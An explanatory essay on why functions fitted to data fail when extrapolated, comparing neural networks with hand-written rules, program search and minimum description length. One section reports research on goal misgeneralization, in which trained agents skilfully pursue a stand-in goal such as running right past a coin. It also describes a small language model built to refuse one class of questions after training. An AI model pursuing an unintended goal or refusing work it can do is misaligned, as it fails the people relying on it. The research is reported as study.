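# AI designs that do not fit functions to data, and whether they avoid extrapolation failures

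## How a fitted function fails away from its data, and what not fitting would mean

Most AI systems in use today are functions fitted to data. A function here is a fixed calculation that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a chess position into a move, or the start of a sentence into a prediction of the next word. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation but leave many of its numbers open (billions, in a large language model). A computer then fits the function to the data by adjusting those numbers until the outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible.

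A function fitted to examples works very well on inputs that resemble them, but the examples don't determine what it will do on other inputs. Other designs have existed for decades, including programs that follow hand-written rules, programs that search for other programs, systems that use an explicit description of the world to prove that an action is safe, and learners that decline to answer questions that their data don't resolve. Part of their appeal is that they might avoid this problem, but whether they do depends on what exactly the problem is.

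### Fitting a line

The simplest case is a straight line, y = ax + b, where the adjustable numbers a and b are the parameters. We can fit it to five examples, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Fitting requires a loss, which measures how badly a line misses the points. A common loss is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If a and b both start at 0, the line lies along the x-axis and the loss is 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30.

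Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers it. In this example, one step with a step size of 0.01 takes a to 0.6 and b to 0.2, and the loss drops from 30 to 3.4. Further steps bring a towards 1 and b towards 0, where the loss is zero. The procedure is the same for a neural network, though its form is far more elaborate than a line and it has vastly more parameters.

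The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs from which the examples come. Interpolation is using the fitted function between its examples. Extrapolation is using it on inputs unlike them, and an extrapolation failure is behavior that was right on the examples but is wrong on those inputs. With one input variable, it is easy to see that x = 2.5 lies inside the data and x = 10 lies outside. There is no such obvious boundary for a photograph with a million pixels, so whether it is unlike the examples is a matter of degree and depends on which features count.

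### Two curves through five points

Compare the line y = x with the curve

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)/1000.

At x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one of the factors in the added term is zero, so the curve and the line agree exactly. Between those points they differ by less than 0.004, too little to see on a graph. At x = 5 the line gives 5 and the curve 5.12. At x = 10 the line gives 10 and the curve 40.24, and at x = 20 the line gives 20 and the curve about 1,880.

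The line and the curve both have zero loss on the five points. Any other loss computed only from the outputs at those points would also be equal for both, because their outputs there are identical. Changing the divisor from 1000 to 336 gives a curve that still passes through all five points and stays within about 0.011 of the line between them, but reaches exactly 100 at x = 10. A suitable divisor and sign can produce any other value there. A sixth measurement at x = 10 would rule out these curves, but multiplying the added term by (x − 10) gives a new family that passes through that point too.

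Almost everyone would still choose the line. That preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favor one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. The bias can come from the hypothesis class, the set of functions the learner can choose from. A learner restricted to straight lines cannot produce the curve. If fifth-degree polynomials are allowed, it can produce either, and something other than the loss must determine which, such as a penalty on large coefficients or the parameters' arbitrary starting values.

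Neural networks are in the same position on a much larger scale. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how many settings of a network's parameters can reach equally low loss while computing their outputs in different ways, and how they then behave differently on new inputs. They also draw on a theory of which settings an ideal Bayesian learner would favor, that is, one that weighs every setting by its prior plausibility and its fit. In this theory each group of neighboring settings around a solution carries a cost of roughly

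n × loss + λ × log n,

where n is the number of examples, the loss is an average per example, and λ measures how complex the solution is. Lower cost wins.

Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than some simpler, wrong one, and a λ that is higher by 5. Bayesian learning then favours the wrong solution until 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, which takes a little over 4,000 examples. The same bias towards simplicity that favoured the line over the curve can therefore also select a wrong answer that fits *worse*. The formula holds for Bayesian learning when n is large, and applying it to gradient descent is an analogy with some experimental support.

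### The assumption comes from outside the data

Extending the line to x = 10 requires an understanding of the process that generated the data, which the data alone don't provide. Suppose x is the force on a metal spring and y is how far it stretches. Within its elastic range, a spring stretches in proportion to the force (Hooke's law), so a line is the right form and the five points are needed only to fix its slope. Without that background knowledge, the same ten numbers would not justify any prediction beyond the five points.

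If the data also include each spring's elastic range, a system can learn to answer "out of range" when the force is too great. But the relation it learns among force, stretch and elastic range is also fitted, and is untested outside the data. Adding a fourth quantity would leave the same problem. People face this problem too when they generalize beyond their own experience, which is the problem of induction.

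The argument also applies to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Suppose a developer sees a system behave well on many examples. Infinitely many functions are consistent with those examples, and some of them behave terribly on other inputs. To expect good behavior there, the developer must assume something about how the function continues. The examples cannot confirm that assumption, so part of the alignment problem is not knowing whether it holds. Newtonian mechanics, for instance, matched observations for about two centuries but fails at speeds near that of light. Good behavior on the examples does not even make good behavior elsewhere more likely without a weaker, probabilistic assumption of the same sort.

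This argument is hard to fault logically, but it is a much weaker forecast because it treats every continuation alike, whereas training favors some over others. Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, presents neural networks as plain curve fitting and stresses how badly one might have expected it to work, since a function with more parameters than examples ought to reproduce the examples and give nonsense everywhere else. Networks with only slightly more parameters than examples do behave like that, but much larger ones improve again, apparently because the larger class contains simpler functions that fit. So the needed assumption holds in a great many cases, at least for new inputs that resemble the training examples, but developers have no way to tell in advance where it stops holding.

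There might be two ways to avoid extrapolation failures. One is a natural fitting procedure that, done properly, always continues the data correctly, perhaps with a signal for when the data are too sparse to determine the right continuation. The other is an AI that does something nobody could describe as fitting a function to data. The conjecture is that such a system would avoid the extrapolation problem, though it might have new and possibly worse problems. As stated, the conjecture includes no design and doesn't define "not fitting".

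### What networks do far from their data

Many neural networks consist of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to it. The most studied of these functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at corners. Training places the corners where the data curve, and beyond the last corner the function continues in a straight line.

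The architecture of these networks makes their predictions follow straight lines far enough from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed that the predictions straighten quickly. For two-layer networks, in an idealized limit of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps, they proved that the slope of the prediction along any direction away from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. They then trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in every case. Networks that had learned quadratic, cosine or square-root functions inside the range therefore went wrong outside it.

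*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) considers a ReLU network fitted to y = x² on inputs from −3 to 3. Above x = 3, the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The error grows without limit as x increases. Current language models mostly use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, so Rocha and colleagues tested them experimentally. A network using one of these, GELU, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Fourteen of the fifteen GELU networks they trained continued in straight lines on both sides of the training range. A network of sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, levelled off at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

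Not all networks extrapolate in a straight line, either. Rocha and colleagues restrict the claim to networks that output an unbounded number and have no internal normalization. They cite experiments on eight datasets in which the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant instead, close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. This failure may be harder to notice than an absurd answer because a middling answer is plausible.

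Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network does extrapolate correctly when the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. The guarantee no longer holds if some directions are missing, and they connect this with spurious correlation. In a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts, for example, the combination "camel, no desert" is a missing direction. Rocha and colleagues add the example of |x|, which consists of two straight pieces with a corner at zero. A ReLU network fits and extrapolates this function with almost no error, provided the corner lies inside the range of the training data. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but a network trained on only three of the teeth will not produce the other forty-seven.

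So these networks have an inductive bias toward continuing roughly in a straight line away from their data, which gives right answers where the true relationship is also linear. Engineers can change this bias. Xu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph such as a road map, on problems like finding shortest paths. The networks could handle larger graphs than any in training when the designers had built the right nonlinear operation into the architecture, leaving only a linear part to learn. The designers supplied the knowledge that made extrapolation work, just as a person supplied Hooke's law for the spring.

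### Learned goals

An extrapolation failure in a system that takes actions can look like skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning trains such a system, called an agent, by adjusting its parameters so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. The result is again a fitted function, from the agent's observations to its actions.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many varied levels. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually past the coin.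 "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in every training level, so the reward gave no basis for preferring one to the other, just as the loss gave no basis for preferring the line to the curve.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Their formal definition requires only that the agent's path be more probable if the agent is optimizing some reward than if it is an arbitrary mechanism, and sets no conditions on the agent's internal workings. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

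CoinRun remains the textbook example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the idea. Much of the later work examines how much variety in training prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that random coin positions in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the experiment and found that training with coins spread over just the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning on the altered levels, without any reward information from them, went for the coin.

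Including a small fraction of training levels that distinguish the true goal from a stand-in does not always teach an agent the true goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why with a short theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and a fraction α of the levels distinguishes the two goals, an agent that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent when α is no larger than ε. In their experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in a maze, or collect keys and open chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the goals, while in the third about 1 percent was enough.

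They propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory this rules the failure out. The strongest version worked at every nonzero fraction tested, but it needed the exact best score for each level, supplied by a purpose-built solver. When it had to estimate that score in the keys-and-chests task, it did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that distinguishing levels are available before deployment and that the reward is correct in them, and the original training levels don't establish either assumption.

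Behavior outside the training data can still be regular, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in small mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of which they had never seen together. Training did not require consistent choices, yet giving each object a single score per agent was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73 percent of held-out pairs. Goals from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. Shape also mattered more than color, but this inductive bias can reverse in another setup. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more than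 shape.

Most of these agents are small and play toy games. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) came closest to demonstrating the failure in a language model, though they built it in deliberately. They trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Then they rewarded correct answers on A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training had selected Alice, who refuses B questions, rather than removing the model's ability to answer them.

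That result proves that such a case is possible but does not show how often one arises by itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general condition goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behavior throughout training but different behavior outside it. Under this condition, training rewards alone do not determine which goal the agent ends up with.

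### Three senses of not fitting a function

"An AI that does not fit a function to data" can mean at least three things, and people who discuss such designs often switch between these meanings.

Not fitting a function can mean learning nothing from data. In a tax calculator, for example, a person writes the rules instead of deriving them from examples. There is no training distribution for an input to fall outside of, but situations can still arise that the person who wrote the rules did not think of.

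Not fitting a function can mean that the system learns a discrete rule or program from data. Rocha and colleagues use family relations as an illustration. From examples of parents and grandparents, a system might learn the rule "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z", which applies unchanged to people it has never encountered. A common kind of fitted model instead gives each known person a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they produce the right relations, so it has no lists for a new family. Whether a system counts as fitted here depends on what produces its answers. A neural network whose output is rounded to yes or no is still a fitted function. Some systems use gradient descent during learning but then extract a program that produces the answers on its own, so they do not count as fitted.

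Not fitting can also mean that the system computes its answer by search or proof when it receives a question. For example, a route planner searches a map for the shortest path each time someone asks, instead of storing a function from pairs of addresses to routes.

These come apart in practice, and one system can satisfy one of them while failing another:

| System | Learns nothing from data | Learns a discrete rule or program | Searches or proves when asked |
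|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that labels photographs | no | no | no |
| Hand-written tax calculator | yes | no | no |
| Route planner with a street map | yes | no | yes |
| Program found from examples, then simply run | no | yes | no |
| AlphaGo | no | no | yes |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the case most likely to mislead, because it looks ahead explicitly but relies on fitted functions to do so. As Davis describes it, one fitted function proposes promising moves, another estimates who is winning, and a search algorithm uses both to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. The search concentrates on lines of play that the fitted functions rate highly, so an error in them on an unfamiliar position can affect the move it chooses.

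The spring example shows why it matters which sense of "not fitting" is meant. A person who knows Hooke's law and has the spring's stiffness from its manufacturer can write y = x into a program without looking at the five points, but the program will be wrong for an overstretched spring. A learner that searches for the shortest program consistent with the points will also return y = x, because the rival curve takes longer to write down. That preference for brevity is itself an inductive bias. A system can validly prove from Hooke's law and the measured slope that a force of 10 gives a stretch of 10, even if the actual spring is no longer elastic at that force.

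## Writing knowledge down as rules and deducing answers

The simplest way to avoid fitting a function is to learn nothing from examples. People write down what they know as facts and if-then rules, and a program called a rule engine deduces answers from them. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued for such programs from 1958 on, and many researchers still expected to build AI this way in the 1980s.

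### Deducing an ancestor

Suppose someone gives a rule engine three facts: Ada is a parent of Ben, Ben is a parent of Cleo, and Cleo is a parent of Dan. They add two rules:

1. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y.
2. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is an ancestor of Y.

The letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. Rule 2 is recursive, meaning that it uses "ancestor" in defining "ancestor".

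Many engines work backward from the question, a method known as backward chaining. If the question is whether Ada is an ancestor of Dan, the steps are as follows:

- Rule 1 would need Ada to be a parent of Dan. The facts don't include that, so the engine tries rule 2.
- Rule 2 needs a child of Ada who is an ancestor of Dan. Ada's only recorded child is Ben, so the question becomes whether Ben is an ancestor of Dan.
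- Rule 1 fails for Ben too, and rule 2 leads to his child Cleo.
- Cleo is a parent of Dan, so rule 1 applies and the answer is yes.

These steps are a proof, and printing them also gives an explanation. A chain of n parent links takes n − 1 uses of rule 2 and one use of rule 1, so the same two rules cover three generations or three thousand, as long as the computer has enough time and memory. If someone adds that Dan is a parent of Eve, the engine can immediately deduce that Ada is an ancestor of Eve, although nobody had Eve in mind when writing the rules.

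If we delete the fact that Ben is a parent of Cleo, the search reaches Ben and stops, because no recorded fact gives him a child. The engine can then abstain, report the missing premise, and work out that any one parent link from either Ada or Ben to either Cleo or Dan would complete the proof. Reasoning from a conclusion back to assumptions that would support it is called abduction. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), an open-source rule engine that performs abduction for whichever facts the programmer marks as open to assumption.

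### The case for rules

A correct rule gives exact answers for inputs of any size. Walid Saba argues in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (Communications of the ACM) that a program containing the definitions of addition and multiplication can evaluate any expression built from them, because the definitions hold for all numbers. Saba also predicts that neural networks will never reason reliably. Their progress has made that prediction outdated, but his argument about rules doesn't depend on it.

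Defenders also value being able to read and repair the system. When an answer is wrong, its proof shows which rules and facts produced it, and a person can correct the faulty one without retraining. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, recommends using knowledge written and checked by people when the rules are readily available or when accuracy and transparency matter most, with income tax as an example.

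### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating blood infections and meningitis. *Details of the Consultation System* gives one of MYCIN's rules in English: if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), then it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

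Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician unfamiliar with its rules for the disease chose the cases from a county hospital's records. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 percent of the time, against an average of 55.5 percent for the faculty and 30 percent for the student.

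MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best-rated faculty member received 50. Because the difference is small and the test had only ten cases, it is better evidence that MYCIN matched specialists than that it beat them. But MYCIN covered every treatable pathogen in those cases, whereas two of the five faculty members each missed one.

Even so, McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that nobody had used MYCIN in production. Some experts told him it would be good enough to sell if someone kept its knowledge current. Others thought it was unusable outside experiments because it didn't detect when it had reached its limits.

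The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a rule system called XCON to check orders for its VAX computers, add missing components and work out where each part should go in the cabinets. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, at 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved about $25 million a year.

The difficulty was maintaining the rules. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit reports that XCON grew from about 750 rules on delivery in 1980 to 2,500 a few years later, and judges that maintenance is probably the largest cost of such a system. DEC set up a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for the work. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway et al. (1987) report that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules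 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense. Examples in Lenat (1995) include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such facts because writers assume every reader knows them.

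Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work and contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Yuxi Liu's history, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), says that about 30 million assertions cost $200 million, or around $7 each. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and by running its own experiments. Liu concludes that this never happened and that the project failed.

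Deduction over so much knowledge was also slow. Cyc's language can express statements about beliefs, hopes and other statements, and no known general method reasons quickly in a language that expressive. So Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, wrote more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, such as one that stores chains of "is located in" ahead of time to look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Lenat's team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort, but turned it off after noticing that over a million consecutive queries to it had timed out.

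It is hard to judge how much Cyc's record counts against the whole approach, because few outsiders could use it. Chaudhri and colleagues note that its restricted licensing kept an open-source community from forming, and that the free version contained only a small fraction of its knowledge. Lenat asked in 1995 how far users would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and Chaudhri and colleagues say the question is still open. They also acknowledge great progress, much of it due to neural networks, on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including translation and language understanding. That progress seems to count against Cyc's approach, even if it doesn't settle the question.

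### Pairing Cyc with a language model

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed using Cyc to complement language models rather than replace them. They conceded that Cyc often knew too little, wrote worse English than a chatbot and answered more slowly. Its advantage was that it gave the full line of reasoning and the source of each fact for every conclusion. They suggested using Cyc to challenge a language model's claims, generate billions of commonsense statements for training, draw multi-step conclusions from a conversation and supply reasons for answers. The language model would draft new assertions for Cyc.

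Their trial of that last idea went only moderately well. They asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language an English question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it listed the date, instead of the person, as what touched the object.

A project with the Cleveland Clinic is a more favorable example. Researchers had a database of patients' genomes and diseases, with many unreliable correlations between mutations and illnesses. Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each correlation, such as ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. The chain often implied another effect, for example slightly raised vitamin D, that the researchers could look for in the patient data. Lenat and Marcus give no success rate.

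Lenat died in 2023, and writers assessing his work since then have mostly shared his aim but rejected his method. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, wrote that getting machines to reason about common sense "still must be done". Tudor and colleagues want to replace Cyc's many reasoners with one small open engine and have a language model translate between English and rules. Their demonstrations, which include chatbots and a simulated household, are much narrower than what Lenat attempted. Chaudhri and colleagues want an open collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library.

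In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) also favor combining the two approaches. They give three reasons logic alone fell short: people can almost never write down everything relevant, few statements are true without exception, and much of what a system needs to know comes from sensory data.

### How hand-written rules fail

Rule writers also generalize from cases they have seen. Rocha and colleagues argue that exact rules extrapolate where fitted approximations don't, but accept that this works only when somebody has supplied the right structure. They add that fitted systems also depend on their designers, though less visibly. When hand-written rules fail because of a person's generalization, that is therefore an extrapolation failure too, but their other failures are not.

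**The effort of acquiring knowledge.** Cyc's staff looked in texts for places where the writer had relied on common sense. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", a reader knows that the head is the horse's. The staff would record that horses have heads and barns don't, then widen the statement as far as it stayed generally true, perhaps to "animals have heads". Widening saved enormous effort, since one rule about biological classification replaced some hundred million separate statements that one kind of living thing is not another. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) recounts that builders of rule systems had often expected to finish this work at the start and gave little thought to maintenance.

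The expense of writing rules is not itself an extrapolation failure, but the person writing them extrapolates when deciding how far to generalize a statement. For example, "Different horses don't share a leg" extends safely to physical objects and their parts, but not to everything that objects have, since two objects can have the same owner.

McCarthy used the word "brittle" for systems that are hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and that usually don't recognize their own limits. When a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first without treatment for the diarrhea. MYCIN represented things like bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death.

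This is effectively an extrapolation failure. The rule writers had drawn on specialists' experience and hundreds of patient records, but the advice was wrong for a kind of case they had not provided for. However, when a user typed the name of a bacterium that was missing from MYCIN's vocabulary, it replied "unrecognized response". The gap was therefore visible only when the input contained an unknown term, not when familiar terms described an unfamiliar situation.

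**The frame problem.** Suppose a robot paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. Two rules describe the effects: painting changes an object's color, and moving changes its position. An engine with only these rules cannot deduce that the object is still blue in the garden, because neither rule implies that moving an object preserves its color. The designer can add a statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N statements, or nearly 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties.

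The usual solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. This requires a logic in which earlier conclusions can be withdrawn when premises are added. For example, a system may conclude that moving an object left its colour unchanged, then learn that the object was moved into a pot of paint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved. The wider problem, still open, is how a system could determine which of its countless beliefs an action affects. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard may also need to update the position of a spoon that was in the cup.

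An engine without the default concludes too little, which is not an extrapolation failure. The default is an assumption that a new action will leave most things unchanged, as familiar actions do, and it can fail just as a fitted function can. It also depends on how the designer describes the world. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence fits "green" and "grue" equally well, just as the five points fit both the line and the curve.

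**False and outdated premises.** A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. One mistaken parent link in the family tree lets the system validly prove false ancestors for everyone below it. Such a typing error has nothing to do with extrapolation, but an outdated rule usually does, because it was right for the cases its authors knew and the world has since changed. MYCIN was finished before physicians understood Legionnaires' disease, and its drug rules needed continual revision as journals reported new side effects, as *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) explains.

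Most of Cyc's premises are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc can deduce that a person watching their daughter's first step is smiling, using premises such as "people love their children" and "happy people smile." They call the result a strong argument rather than a proof, and warn that long chains of usually-true steps can lead to error. Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each of 100 premises held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would hold only about 37 percent of the time.

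**Reading "not listed" as "false".** With the link between Ben and Cleo deleted, many engines would answer that Ada is not an ancestor of Dan rather than abstain, because they treat whatever they cannot prove as false. This convention, the closed-world assumption, suits a train timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but it is wrong for family records with gaps. s(CASP) avoids the confusion by using different symbols for "there is no evidence that X flies" and "X does not fly", but the programmer still has to choose the right one.

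Tudor and colleagues give the rule that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is abnormal, with penguins as the known exception. If someone adds an ostrich and records only that it is a bird, the engine concludes that it flies. This is an extrapolation failure, because the rule was right about the birds its author considered but is wrong about a new one. A stricter engine would require proof that the bird is not an ostrich, not injured and not in a cage, and would leave nearly all everyday questions unanswered. Designers add defaults to get answers to these questions, and accept that some will be wrong.

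## Searching for programs instead of fitting curves

The builders of Cyc had to think of every rule themselves. In program induction, a computer finds a rule by trying many small programs and keeping one that reproduces a set of examples. The computer still learns from data, but the result is a rule that a person can read, and it may be the same rule that produced the data.

### Chollet's case against curves

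François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library and the ARC series of visual puzzles, is the best-known advocate of this approach. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a large parametric curve that works like a database. Training fills the database and then freezes it, after which the network can only look things up and interpolate between them. If someone asks for instructions in pirate language for sorting a Python list, the network retrieves a sorting recipe and a style and combines them. This works for requests close to the training data. Chollet's example of failure is a network that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training photographs included no sofas.

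Addition illustrates the argument better. According to Chollet, a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written digit by digit becomes very accurate but never stops making occasional mistakes. He attributes this to using a continuous function, whose output changes gradually with its input, to represent a rule made of discrete steps. The sums 4998 + 1 and 4999 + 1 differ in one digit, but their answers, 4999 and 5000, differ in all four. A continuous function can approximate this jump with a very steep slope, but training has to put that slope in the right place for every possible carry. A few lines of code can instead implement the primary-school method, which adds one column at a time from the right and carries a 1 when the total exceeds 9, and the same code works for numbers of any length.

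Chollet calls what networks do "local generalization" and contrasts it with "extreme generalization", the ability to handle a new situation with little or no new data. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas engineers can derive the trajectory from physics and succeed within a few attempts. A program that captures the rule behind the data would likewise not need examples near every new case.

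The same chapter's claim that larger networks have made no progress on unfamiliar problems is out of date. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best contest entry of 2026 scored 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles from ARC's second edition, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier. But some of the leading systems use a network to write programs that produce their answers, so their success is hardly evidence against searching for programs.

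### How the search works

An ARC puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, one before and one after some hidden change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Suppose that in three such pairs the second grid is a mirror image of the first, with the red cells turned blue. A program search could go like this:

1. Someone chooses a language of primitives, the basic operations from which the computer builds programs. Say there are 20, including "mirror", "rotate", "recolor red to blue" and "delete green cells".
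2. The computer generates candidates. Enumeration goes through them in order of length: 20 programs with one step, 400 with two, 8,000 with three. Evolutionary search starts with a random batch instead, keeps the candidates that come closest to the right grids, and makes new ones by altering or splicing them.
3. The computer runs each candidate on the examples. "Mirror" alone puts every shape in the right place but leaves the red cells red, so it fails. "Mirror, then recolor" reproduces all three grids.
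4. The computer chooses among the programs that passed. "Mirror, recolor, then delete green cells" also passes if none of the examples contains green, but it is longer, so the two-step program wins.
5. The computer runs the chosen program on the new grid.

If the new grid contains a green cell, the answer depends on the choice in step 4, and none of the examples bears on that choice. This is the same problem as with the line and the curve. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025), a survey of methods that combine such searches with neural networks, accordingly describes the goal as learning functions from data, as in classical machine learning. The hypothesis class is different, though. In a language like the one above, "mirror the grid, whatever its size" is a single instruction, while a slight bend between two examples is awkward to express.

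### Counting bits

The usual way to make "prefer the shorter program" precise is the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It selects the program that minimizes

L(program) + L(data given program),

where L is a length in bits. The first term is the cost of writing the program down. The second is the cost of whatever else a person would need, given the program and the inputs, to recover the outputs exactly.

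For example, in a language with 16 symbols (the ten digits, x, *, <, =, "if" and "else"), each symbol takes 4 bits, because 16 is 2⁴. The program "x * 2" has three symbols, so it takes 12 bits. The program "if x < 5 x * 2 else 0" doubles numbers below 5 and returns 0 for all others. It has nine symbols, so it takes 36 bits. If every example has x below 5 and an output of twice x, both programs reproduce the data exactly. The second term is then zero for both, so MDL selects the shorter program, "x * 2".

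We can also express this preference as a probability. A prior that gives each program of L bits a weight of 2^−L favors the 12-bit program "x * 2" over the 36-bit program by 2^(36 − 12) = 2²⁴, or about 17 million to one. A Bayesian learner multiplies this prior by the probability of the data under each program. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns that product into the sum that MDL minimizes, so both methods rank the programs in the same order.

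Because of the second term, MDL can still select a program that some of the data contradict. With 20 examples, correcting one wrong output means stating which example it is (log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits) and what the output should be (4 bits for a single digit), so each correction adds about 8.3 bits. Suppose the longer program is the true one, and a few of the 20 examples have x of 5 or more, with an output of 0. With one such example, "x * 2" takes 12 + 8.3 = 20.3 bits, still less than the longer program's 36, so MDL selects it and in effect treats the zero as a faulty measurement. The total rises to 28.6 bits with two such examples and 37 with three, at which point MDL narrowly favors the longer program.

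So three observations are enough to overturn odds of 17 million to one. The odds also depend on the language, since a designer could add a single symbol meaning "double below 5, otherwise 0".

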